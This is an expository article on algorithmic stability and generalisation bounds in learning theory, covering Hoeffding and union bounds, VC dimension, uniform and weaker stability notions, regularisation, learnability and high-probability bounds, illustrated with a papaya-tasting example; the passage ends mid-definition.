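# Algorithmic stability and generalisation bounds: how added noise keeps adaptively trained predictors reliable

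## Training error, true error and the gap between them

A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one of its training examples barely changes its output. Algorithmic stability helps to answer a basic question of statistical learning theory, which is when to trust a predictor's score on its own training data. A spam filter that makes no mistakes on the 10,000 messages used to build it may do very well on tomorrow's mail or no better than a coin flip, and you can't tell which from the training score alone. If the algorithm that produced the filter is stable, the training score is a good guide to how the filter will do on new mail.

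Rogers, Devroye and Wagner proved the first generalisation bounds based on stability in the 1970s, and Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, extended them to large families of algorithms. Later work adds random noise to what an algorithm reports, to deal with analysts proposing new hypotheses after seeing how earlier ones did on the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem, which the classical guarantees do not allow for.

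### Two kinds of risk

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn to predict from colour and softness which papayas taste good. Each papaya the newcomer tastes is one example z, with two features and a label (tasty or not). The sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) is n such examples, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A predictor, or hypothesis, h assigns a label to every combination of colour and softness. Its loss ℓ(h, z), a number in [0,1], measures how badly it does on z. For the papayas, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

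The whole subject turns on two averages of this loss. The population risk of h is its expected loss on a new example Z from the distribution, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the sample:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h, Z)]  and  R_S(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)].

We want to know the population risk R(h) of a predictor h, but we can compute only its empirical risk R_S(h) on the training sample S. The generalisation gap is the difference R(h) − R_S(h), which is positive when h does better on the training sample than on the population. The excess risk of h is R(h) minus the lowest population risk of any predictor in the class H under consideration. Empirical risk minimisation is the algorithm that outputs the predictor in H with the lowest empirical risk.

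Suppose the tasty papayas are exactly those inside a certain square in the colour-softness plane, and that half of all papayas fall there. Consider a predictor that looks each papaya up in the sample, returns the recorded label if it finds an exact match, and otherwise returns "not tasty". Its empirical risk is 0, the lowest possible, so empirical risk minimisation may well select it if the class contains it. But a new papaya almost never matches an old one exactly, so the predictor labels nearly all new papayas "not tasty" and is wrong half the time. Its population risk and generalisation gap are therefore both 1/2.

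The constant rule "no papaya is tasty" also has population risk 1/2, but its empirical risk comes out near 1/2, so the gap is small. The rule is still useless, with an excess risk of 1/2 in any class that contains the true square. A small gap therefore means only that the training error is close to the true error, not that either is low.

### A predictor fixed in advance

For a predictor chosen before anyone looks at the data, the gap is easy to control. The tool is an inequality from Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, first published in 1963, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its mean. According to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved on these results until 1995. For losses in [0,1] and any t > 0,

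P( |R_S(h) − R(h)| > t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for t gives the more useful form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

|R(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.689 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. Suppose the newcomer fixes the rule "no papaya is tasty", whose true error is 50%, and then tastes 10,000 papayas. The observed error will fall between 48.6% and 51.4% with probability at least 95%. The margin doesn't depend on any property of papayas, the number of features or the complexity of the rule. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

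Hoeffding's bound is somewhat cautious. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares it with the usual normal approximation. To estimate an error rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the approximation requires about 10,000 examples, while the one-sided Hoeffding bound requires about 15,000. Unlike the approximation, Hoeffding's bound is guaranteed to hold at every sample size, not only in the limit.

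### Where the argument breaks

The same formula does not apply to the training error of a trained predictor, which can differ from the true error by more than 0.0136. The memoriser's gap, for example, is 0.5 on every sample. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, attribute this to using the same sample both to select the model and to evaluate it.

Hoeffding's inequality requires the losses on the n examples to be independent and each to have mean R(h). A predictor fixed in advance meets both requirements, because the only randomness is in the draw of the examples. The memoriser h_S built from S has loss 0 at every zᵢ in S, for every sample S, so the mean of that loss is 0 and not R(h_S) = 1/2. The average loss on S therefore doesn't estimate the population risk. Dekel and Andrew (2011), in *Finite Hypothesis Classes*, point out that independence also fails, because changing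 z₁ can change which predictor the algorithm picks, and that changes the loss at z₂.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) describes this in another way, which is perhaps easier to remember. For each predictor h, call a sample bad if R_S(h) is far from R(h). Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the bad samples for h have total probability at most δ, but it doesn't identify them, and they can differ between predictors. An algorithm can therefore respond to every sample S with a predictor for which S is bad, as the memorising algorithm does. A memoriser built from last year's papayas looks perfect only on the sample that produced it, and will get about half of this year's papayas wrong, as the inequality predicts.

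The standard remedy is a holdout set, which is data kept out of training and used only to check the finished predictor. The predictor is fixed independently of the holdout data, so the 0.0136 margin applies again. However, the holdout set takes labelled data that could have been used for training, and the margin covers only one check.

A gap can also arise without memorisation. Suppose the newcomer writes down 1,000 rules that amount to coin flips, each with population risk 1/2, then tastes 100 papayas and keeps the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. That rule will typically get only about 34 of the 100 wrong, which leaves a gap of about 0.16. None of the rules has stored anything about the sample, so the gap comes entirely from choosing the best of 1,000.

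### Paying for a list of hypotheses

The classical repair is to ask for a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once. Suppose that the list of k hypotheses is complete before the data arrive. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allow each hypothesis a failure probability of δ/k in Hoeffding's inequality, add up the k failures, and the total is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis on the list satisfies

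|R(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

The statement holds for the whole list at once, so it holds for whichever entry the algorithm outputs, however the algorithm chose it. For the 1,000 coin-flip rules and 100 papayas, the margin is 0.23, which is larger than the gap of 0.16.

The price of a longer list grows only like √(log k / n). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05:

| Hypotheses on the list (k) | Margin for all of them at once |
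| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0136 |
| 20 | 0.0183 |
| 1,000 | 0.0230 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0296 |

Going from one hypothesis to a million only roughly doubles the margin, provided the list is complete beforehand. The guarantee no longer holds if the analyst writes later hypotheses after seeing how the earlier ones scored.

The same bound also limits the excess risk of empirical risk minimisation, by a short argument that Dekel and Andrew give. Let t be the margin, ĥ the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk and h* the one with the lowest population risk. Then

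R(ĥ) ≤ R_S(ĥ) + t ≤ R_S(h*) + t ≤ R(h*) + 2t.

The outer steps use the margin, once for ĥ and once for h*. The middle step holds because ĥ minimises the empirical risk. The excess risk is therefore at most 2t.

For the papayas, a natural class is the set of rectangles in the colour-softness plane, with "tasty" inside and "not tasty" outside. Four numbers determine a rectangle, so a computer that stores each in 64 bits can represent at most 2²⁵⁶ of them. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 177, and the margin at n = 10,000 is about 0.095. If one of the rectangles is exactly right, as it is on this island (provided the computer can represent the true square), a sharper argument from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David applies. Any rectangle that fits the sample perfectly then has population risk at most ln(k/δ)/n, or about 0.018.

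Writing down a memoriser means storing up to 10,000 tasty papayas at 128 bits each, or 1.28 million bits in all. The margin for a list of that size is about 6.7. Since the loss never exceeds 1, the bound rightly guarantees nothing.

The bound is also too loose to be useful for many predictors that work. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, applies it to a 100-megabyte neural network, which is small by current standards. Guaranteeing an excess error of at most 20 percentage points, with a probability of only one half, would take about 28 billion examples. The bound is loose partly because the union bound treats two networks as separate risks even if they differ by 0.00001 in a single parameter and make almost the same mistakes.

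### Infinite classes

Uniform convergence guarantees hold for every hypothesis in a class at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, extended them to infinite classes by counting the labellings a class can produce on a finite set of points instead of counting its hypotheses. Infinitely many straight lines divide the colour-softness plane, but they produce only finitely many labellings of any finite set of papayas. In the version given in Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization*, the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on 2n points replaces k. The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane d is 3, and for linear rules on p features it is p +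 1. When d is finite, the number of labellings on 2n points is at most (2en/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718, so its logarithm grows only like d·log n. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses the margin √( (8/n)·[d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)] ). For straight lines with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.16, twelve times the margin for a single fixed rule.

Uniform convergence guarantees do not help much for large neural networks. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that they could require trillions of examples on tasks where networks do well with thousands. Nagarajan constructs settings, with more parameters than the data require, in which every possible uniform convergence bound is vacuous.

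### Examining the algorithm instead

All of these bounds are looser when an algorithm could output more hypotheses, including ones it would never choose. Bousquet and Elisseeff instead study how the algorithm responds to changes in its data. This lets them bound the gap for the one predictor that the algorithm returns without describing the space it came from. Rogers and Wagner had already applied this approach in 1978 to nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new papaya by a vote among the most similar ones in the sample. Its VC dimension is infinite, so the bounds in the previous paragraphs give no guarantee for it. But replacing one papaya in the sample affects only the votes that include the old or the new one, and this insensitivity is enough to control the error.

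### Notation

Two datasets of size n are neighbouring if they differ in one example. Differential privacy, which appears in the table, limits how much a randomised algorithm's output can depend on any one record. It began as a way to protect people's records.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| n | Number of examples in the sample |
| k | Number of hypotheses compared, or of questions asked, on the same sample |
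| δ | Failure probability: the chance, over the draw of the data, that a bound does not hold |
| γ | Uniform stability: replacing any one training example changes the loss at any test point by at most γ |
| ε, δ_p | Differential privacy: on neighbouring datasets, the probability of any set of outputs differs by at most a factor e^ε plus δ_p |
| η | Step size: the multiple of the gradient by which gradient descent moves the parameters at each update |

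All logarithms are natural. Many textbooks write ε for the margin of error, which is t in the formulas above. δ concerns an unlucky draw of the data and is unrelated to δ_p, which concerns the algorithm's internal randomness.

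## What uniform stability means and why it bounds the average gap

Uniform stability puts a number on the idea that no single training example should matter much. Write A(S) for the predictor that a learning algorithm A returns from the sample S. The algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter γ if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every possible example z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ.

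This condition is strict because it must hold for the worst pair of datasets and the worst test point, even if the data distribution would almost never produce them. But it concerns only losses, so two predictors with very different parameters count as close if they make similar predictions. For a randomised algorithm, ℓ(A(S), z) is the expected loss over the algorithm's random choices.

Bousquet and Elisseeff, who introduced uniform stability, defined it by removing an example instead of replacing it. If removing any one example changes the loss by at most β, then replacing one changes it by at most 2β, because a replacement is a removal followed by an insertion. Recent work such as *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (2026) uses replacement, and γ is defined that way here.

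Suppose the newcomer to the papaya island only wants to predict how likely a papaya is to be tasty. The label y is 1 for tasty and 0 for not, the prediction p is the share of tasty papayas in a sample of n, and the loss is (p − y)². Replacing one papaya in the sample moves p by at most 1/n, which changes the loss by at most 2/n. For n = 10,000, the algorithm is therefore uniformly stable with γ = 0.0002.

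### Swapping a training example with a fresh one

If an algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter γ, its expected generalisation gap lies between −γ and γ. The proof uses a sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and one further example z′, all drawn independently from the same distribution. S⁽ⁱ⁾ denotes S with z′ in place of zᵢ.

1. The example z′ is new to A(S), so E[R(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′)].
2. The expected empirical risk, E[R_S(A(S))], is the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)]. Here the test point zᵢ is one that the algorithm trained on.
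3. Now swap zᵢ and z′. All n + 1 examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the swap leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and zᵢ into z′, and therefore E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′)].
4. Subtracting the empirical risk from the population risk gives E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) · Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′)].
5. S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ are neighbouring datasets, so every difference in the sum lies between −γ and γ. So does their average.

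Line 4 is an identity that holds for any algorithm, stable or not. The gap compares one predictor on old and new data. The identity rewrites it as a comparison of two predictors on the same point z′, one trained with z′ and one without it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that the argument needs no concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's.

A direct calculation gives an expected gap of 2v/n for the newcomer's prediction p, where v is the variance of the label. If half of all papayas are tasty, then v = 1/4, and with n = 10,000 the expected gap is 0.00005, a quarter of the upper bound given by γ.

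The proof uses independence twice. Line 1 requires z′ to be independent of the sample, because otherwise the loss at z′ would not average to the population risk. Line 3 requires zᵢ to be independent of the other training examples, as z′ is. Suppose every message in the spam filter's training data appears five times. Replacing one copy leaves the other four in the data, so line 3 fails. The argument still works if we replace all five copies at once, but the bound is then 5γ.

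The result also bounds only the average signed gap over samples. If the gap were 0.3 on half of all samples and −0.3 on the other half, the average would be zero. Showing that a stable algorithm's gap is small on nearly every sample requires a further argument.

### Classifiers under the 0-1 loss

A deterministic classifier has a loss of 0 or 1 at every point, so replacing a training example changes the loss at any point by 0 or 1. If γ = 0, the algorithm returns the same classifier whatever the data, as Bousquet and Elisseeff point out. Every other deterministic classification algorithm has γ = 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

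This happens even with empirical risk minimisation over two hypotheses. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives an example due to Kutin and Niyogi. In papaya terms, the algorithm chooses between "every papaya is tasty" and "no papaya is tasty" by following the majority label in the sample. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and n = 10,001. Replacing one papaya reverses the majority only if the labels were split 5,001 to 5,000, the papaya removed had the majority label and its replacement has the other. The probability of this is about 0.004, but when it happens the loss changes by 1 at every point, so γ = 1.

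The average gap is still tiny. Each reversal adds exactly 1 to the sum in line 4, so the expected gap is also about 0.004. Uniform stability doesn't reflect this because the near-tied datasets alone determine its value, however rare they are.

### Weaker kinds of stability

Several weaker definitions replace some of the worst cases with averages. The first three below come from Bousquet and Elisseeff, in replacement form, and the fourth from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The letter β stands for the permitted change.

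- Hypothesis stability: E|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)| ≤ β for every i, where z is a fresh example that is in neither dataset.
- Pointwise hypothesis stability: E|ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ)| ≤ β for every i. The test point is now the example that the replacement takes out.
- Error stability: |R(A(S)) − R(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾))| ≤ β for every sample, every i and every replacement.
- On-average replace-one stability: the right-hand side of line 4 lies between −β and β.

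The memoriser only looks up recorded labels, so the choice of test point matters a lot. Replacing one papaya almost never affects the prediction for a fresh one, but it often changes the prediction for the papaya that was removed. The table gives the smallest value each definition allows for three algorithms when half of all papayas are tasty. For the majority vote, the labels are coin flips and n = 10,001.

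| | Memoriser | Majority vote | Always "not tasty" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform stability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Hypothesis stability | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Error stability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On-average replace-one stability | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Expected generalisation gap | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0 |

The last two rows agree because of the identity in line 4. On-average replace-one stability is therefore equivalent to a small expected gap, so it is the weakest condition that guarantees one. It is also the hardest to verify without already knowing the gap.

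The memoriser has perfect hypothesis stability and perfect error stability, so neither property can bound the gap between training error and true error. Hypothesis stability does control the leave-one-out error, which is found by training the algorithm n times, each time without one of the examples, and testing each predictor on the example it did not see. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that if an algorithm has hypothesis stability β when an example is removed, and losses lie in [0,1], the mean square difference between the leave-one-out error and the true error is at most 1/(2n) + 3β. Pointwise hypothesis stability gives the same bound for the difference between training error and true error, with β now measuring the effect of replacing an example.

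Error stability requires only that the overall risk change little when a few training examples are removed. It is too weak to bound the training gap, but *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) treats it as the more natural condition for cross-validation, where hypothesis stability is stronger than necessary. The accuracy of cross-validation depends on whether losses stay similar after the removal, even if the predictors themselves differ.

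Uniform stability with parameter γ implies all the others with β = γ. Pointwise hypothesis stability implies on-average replace-one stability with the same β, by the swap in line 3, and hypothesis stability with 2β. For the second claim, if example a replaces example b and the test point is a fresh z, we can first replace b by z and then z by a. Each step changes the loss at z by at most β on average.

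The reverse implications do not hold. The memoriser has hypothesis stability but not pointwise hypothesis stability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a variant of the majority vote that is only on-average stable. When the vote is nearly tied, this algorithm picks its hypothesis by whether the number of tasty papayas is odd or even. With coin-flip labels, a near-tie occurs at least half the time, and changing one label then reverses the choice. Pointwise hypothesis stability therefore stays at about 1/4 or more however large the sample. The gap still shrinks to zero because there are only two hypotheses.

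Strictly, hypothesis stability implies only an average version of error stability, although Bousquet and Elisseeff state that it implies error stability itself. Hypothesis stability is an average over samples, while their definition of error stability must hold for every sample.

### Nearest neighbours and the first stability bounds

Nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a papaya by a vote among the k most similar training papayas, has much the same problem as the memoriser. When k = 1 and no two papayas are identical, each training papaya is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is always 0 and gives no information about the error on new papayas.

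Removing one papaya from the training set can change the predicted label of a new one only if the removed papaya was among its k nearest neighbours, which by symmetry has probability k/n. Hypothesis stability is therefore strong when k is small compared with n. Uniform stability gives no useful guarantee for these labels, because it covers the worst case, and a single replacement may overturn a two-to-one vote somewhere. If the algorithm reports the share of votes instead of a label, one replacement changes its output by at most 1/k, but for fixed k this bound does not improve with more data.

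Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied local rules of this kind through their leave-one-out error. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution free inequalities for the deleted and holdout error estimates*, quote the 1978 bound on the mean square difference between the leave-one-out error and the true error as (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n². For k = 1 and n = 10,000, the root mean square difference is at most 0.025, whatever the distribution of papayas. Devroye and Wagner then proved that the probability of a large difference falls exponentially with n. Neither paper used the word stability in its present sense, and Kearns and Ron named hypothesis stability two decades later.

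The bound gets worse as k grows. Bousquet and Elisseeff find this counter-intuitive because a vote among many neighbours should be more robust to noise. Sharper bounds on the leave-one-out error do not depend on k.

### Why a penalty on large parameters gives stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff's main positive result is that a large family of practical methods is uniformly stable because these methods penalise large parameters.

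Without a regularisation penalty, a single training example can determine the predictor. Suppose a predictor multiplies a single feature x by a number w, and the loss is |wx − y|. If 9,999 of the 10,000 training examples have x = 0, w has no effect on their loss, so the last example alone determines w. If that example has x = 0.01 and y = 1, empirical risk minimisation sets w = 100 to fit it. Changing its label to −1 changes w to −100, and the prediction at x = 1 changes from 100 to −100.

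Adding λw² to the empirical risk, with λ = 0.01, removes the flatness. The minimiser is now w = 0.00005 with the old label and −0.00005 with the new one.

In the general case, w is a vector of parameters, and the prediction for an input x is the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. The inputs have length at most κ. The loss is convex in the prediction and changes by at most σ for each unit of change in the prediction. It follows that the loss changes by at most σκ for each unit of distance that w moves. The algorithm minimises

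F_S(w) = R_S(w) + λ‖w‖².

Let w minimise F_S and w′ minimise F_S′, where S′ has z′ in place of zᵢ, and let D = ‖w − w′‖ be the distance between them. The penalty makes each objective curve upwards from its minimum at least as fast as λ times the squared distance, so

F_S(w′) − F_S(w) ≥ λD²  and  F_S′(w) − F_S′(w′) ≥ λD².

Add the two inequalities. The penalties cancel on the left, and so do the losses on the n − 1 examples that the datasets share. Only the losses on zᵢ and z′ remain:

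2λD² ≤ (1/n) · [ℓ(w′, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ) + ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′)] ≤ 2σκD/n.

Hence D ≤ σκ/(λn). Moving w by this distance changes the loss at any test point by at most σκ times as much, so

γ ≤ σ²κ²/(λn).

If a training example is removed rather than replaced, the bracket contains only one pair of losses and the bound halves to σ²κ²/(2λn), the form Bousquet and Elisseeff state. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, like Zhao, give a bound twice as large as the replacement bound, because their proofs use the curvature of only one of the two objectives.

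With σ = κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the bound is γ = 1/(0.01 × 10,000) = 0.01. These are realistic values for a support vector machine, which fits a linear boundary with a penalty of this kind. Its usual loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) for labels y = ±1 and output f(x), has σ = 1. The theorem also covers kernel methods, which are linear in a space of transformed inputs that may have infinitely many dimensions. The Gaussian kernel has κ = 1. The analysis omits the constant offset that support vector machines normally add to their output.

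The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, whereas the bounds based on counting hypotheses or on VC dimension grow with it. What matters is the strength of the penalty, and a strong penalty has its own cost. For any fixed parameter vector v,

E[R(w)] ≤ E[R_S(w)] + γ ≤ E[R_S(w) + λ‖w‖²] + γ ≤ R(v) + λ‖v‖² + γ.

The first step uses stability, the second adds a non-negative term, and the third holds because w minimises the penalised objective. So the algorithm does almost as well as v on average, apart from γ and a bias of λ‖v‖² due to the penalty. Zhao describes the choice of λ as a balance between the two. For ‖v‖ = 1, σ = κ = 1 and n = 10,000:

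| λ | Stability term γ | Bias λ‖v‖² | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 |

The best choice is λ = 1/√n, which gives a total of 2/√n. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that an algorithm that is stable in their sense has to depart significantly from empirical risk minimisation and accept some extra training errors. Gradient descent with few, small steps can also be stable without a penalty.

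### Using margins to repair the 0-1 loss

The support vector machine's bound is for a loss that varies smoothly with its output. The error rate of the resulting classifier, which uses only the sign of the output, still has γ = 1 or 0. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by using a loss that lies between the two, called the margin loss. For a chosen margin ρ > 0, this loss is 1 when the output has the wrong sign, 0 when it has the right sign and an absolute value of at least ρ, and falls linearly from 1 to 0 in between.

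If replacing one training example changes the output by at most c at every input, it changes the margin loss by at most c/ρ. The margin loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. In the worked case, where c is 0.01, the expected error rate on new data is therefore at most the expected margin loss on the training data plus 0.01/ρ.

With ρ = 1, the extra term is 0.01, but a correctly classified training example with an output of 0.3 counts as 0.7 of an error. With ρ = 0.1, the extra term rises to 0.1, but the same example counts as fully correct. The repair works well for classifiers that are right by a wide margin on most of their training data.

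### Stable and useless

The rule "no papaya is tasty" is useless even though it is perfectly stable. It has γ = 0 only because it ignores its data.

Stability also does not favour sensible predictors over perverse ones. Suppose a stable spam filter has an average margin loss of 0.02, and a second algorithm trains the same filter but reports one minus its loss, as if every judgement were reversed. The second algorithm has the same γ but an average loss of 0.98. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, make the general point that the definition of uniform stability does not privilege any particular form of hypothesis. Whether a stable algorithm also fits the data depends on separate assumptions about the problem.

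### Stability and learnability

Stability and a good fit to the training data are together enough for learning, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, in a suitable sense, both are also necessary. Under their definition, a problem is learnable if some algorithm's expected excess risk tends to 0 as n grows, at a rate that holds for every data distribution.

A binary classification problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, and empirical risk minimisation then solves it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work in a more general setting due to Vapnik, where a hypothesis can be any object and the loss any bounded function of a hypothesis and an example. Some problems in this setting are trivially learnable without uniform convergence because one hypothesis has a lower loss than all the others on every example. Empirical risk minimisation always picks that hypothesis, however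 complex the rest of the class is.

Their main example, which is less trivial, is to find the centre of a cloud of points when some coordinates are missing. A hypothesis h is a point at distance at most 1 from the origin in a high-dimensional space. Each example consists of a point x and a switch for every coordinate, and the loss is the distance from h to x, counting only the coordinates whose switch is on. Suppose x is always the origin and the switches are independent coin flips. The best hypothesis is then the origin, with population risk 0.

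If there are more than 2ⁿ coordinates, then with probability above 0.63 at least one has its switch off in all n examples. The point one unit along that coordinate has an empirical risk of 0 but a population risk of 1/2, since a new example has the switch on half the time. Uniform convergence fails, and empirical risk minimisation may return this point instead of the origin. With infinitely many coordinates, such a point exists almost surely at every sample size. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then add a small term to the loss that makes the empirical minimiser unique. This minimiser has a population risk of at least 1/2, while the origin's is at most 0.01.

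Adding the penalty from the previous argument makes the problem learnable. The loss is convex in h and changes by at most about 1 per unit of distance, so with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01 the average excess risk is at most about 0.02 in any number of dimensions. The misleading point still exists, with its gap of 1/2, but the penalised algorithm does not return it. Ebtekar and colleagues list other problems that are learnable without uniform convergence, including some in multiclass classification and high-dimensional linear regression.

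The general theorem needs a notion of stability between uniform and on-average replace-one stability. An algorithm is uniform replace-one stable with parameter β if, for every sample, all possible replacements and every test point z,

(1/n) · Σᵢ |ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z) − ℓ(A(S), z)| ≤ β.

This property averages over the position of the replaced example, whereas uniform stability considers the worst case over positions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable if and only if some algorithm has this property with β tending to 0 and has an empirical risk that approaches the lowest possible empirical risk on average, for every distribution.

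If a β-uniformly stable algorithm's empirical risk exceeds the minimum by e on average, its expected excess risk is at most β + e, because the minimum empirical risk is on average no higher than the lowest population risk.

For the other direction, take any algorithm that learns the problem and run it on only the first √n examples. With n = 10,000, it uses 100 and ignores 9,900. Replacing an ignored example changes nothing, so with losses in [0,1] the average change in loss over all positions is at most 100/10,000 = 0.01. Because √n grows without limit, the algorithm still learns, though more slowly. It also comes close to minimising the empirical risk on all 10,000 examples, because it works for every distribution, including the uniform distribution over those 10,000, and the 100 examples are much like a sample from that distribution.

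The theorem guarantees that a stable algorithm exists for every learnable problem, but other algorithms that learn it may be unstable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an extreme case in which the hypotheses are finite sets of numbers and the loss is 1 when the set contains the example. An algorithm that returns its own sample as the set has an empirical risk of 1. If the distribution is continuous, its population risk is 0, the best possible. (To handle other distributions, it returns the empty set whenever two training examples coincide.)

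Ordinary uniform stability is too strong a condition for the theorem when algorithms are deterministic. Choosing between "every papaya is tasty" and "no papaya is tasty" is an easily learnable problem, but only rules that ignore the data are uniformly stable on it. The algorithm that uses the first 100 examples is not uniformly stable either, because replacing one of them may change its output completely.

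If the algorithm instead draws its 100 examples at random from the 10,000, it includes any given example with probability 0.01. Replacing that example changes the expected loss at any test point by at most 0.01, so the algorithm is uniformly stable with γ = 0.01. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this construction to prove that, when randomised algorithms are allowed, a problem is learnable if and only if some algorithm is uniformly stable, with γ tending to 0, and comes close to the minimum empirical risk on every sample. This stability applies only to the expected loss, whereas differential privacy requires the whole distribution of outputs to stay close.

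## From the average gap to a guarantee that rarely fails

A small average gap does not guarantee a small gap on any one sample, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. For example, the rule "no papaya is tasty" has a γ and an average gap of exactly 0, but when n = 10,000 its training error typically differs from its true error by about 0.005.

Markov's inequality is the usual way to get from an average to a statement about single samples. If a non-negative quantity has mean m, it exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out that this does not work for the gap, which can be negative. For algorithms that minimise the empirical risk, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the average absolute gap is at most of order γ + 1/√n. Markov's inequality applies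 to the absolute gap, but the resulting bound grows like 1/δ.

That growth becomes a problem when one guarantee has to cover many uses of an algorithm. Suppose a company trains 1,000 spam filters and wants the bounds for all of them to hold at once with probability 95%. By the union bound, it is enough that each bound fails with probability at most 0.00005. Compared with a single filter at δ = 0.05, 1/δ rises from 20 to 20,000, but ln(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 9.9. The bounds in this section depend on δ only through ln(1/δ) or its square root, except for one that uses the mean square of the gap.

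### McDiarmid's inequality and the extra √n

Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained the first general bound of this kind in 2002 from McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any function that no single input can move far. Let X = f(W₁, …, Wₙ), where the inputs are independent and changing Wⱼ alone changes f by at most cⱼ. Then for any t > 0,

P( X − E[X] ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²) ).

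For an average of n losses in [0,1], each cⱼ is 1/n and the right-hand side is exp(−2nt²), as in Hoeffding's inequality.

Now let X be the generalisation gap G(S) = R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) of a uniformly stable algorithm, and replace one training example zᵢ.

1. The population risk changes by at most γ.
2. The losses on the other n − 1 examples change by at most γ each, which moves the empirical risk by at most γ.
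3. The loss in position i may change by as much as 1, which moves the empirical risk by at most 1/n.
4. So every cⱼ is at most 2γ + 1/n, and the sum of their squares is at most n(2γ + 1/n)².

The mean of G is at most γ. Setting the right-hand side of McDiarmid's inequality equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G(S) ≤ γ + (2γ√n + 1/√n) · √( ln(1/δ)/2 ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.061 for the newcomer who predicts the share of tasty papayas (γ = 0.0002) and 2.47 for the penalised learner with γ = 0.01. No gap can exceed 1, so the second bound guarantees nothing. More data doesn't help if γ shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, because 2γ√n then stays constant. This case matters because the penalty that gave the best average guarantee in the previous section has γ = 1/√n, which keeps 2γ√n at 2.

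The factor √n arises because McDiarmid's inequality uses only the size of each change. If n independent inputs each change a quantity by about 2γ, up or down, the total change is typically about 2γ√n, as in a random walk. Some functions do fluctuate this much, but the gap fluctuates less because it is an average of n terms, one for each training example, whose fluctuations largely cancel.

### Terms that hardly correlate

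Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, make this cancellation precise. As before, S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the sample with a fresh example z′ in place of zᵢ. Define

gᵢ(S) = E[ R(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) ],

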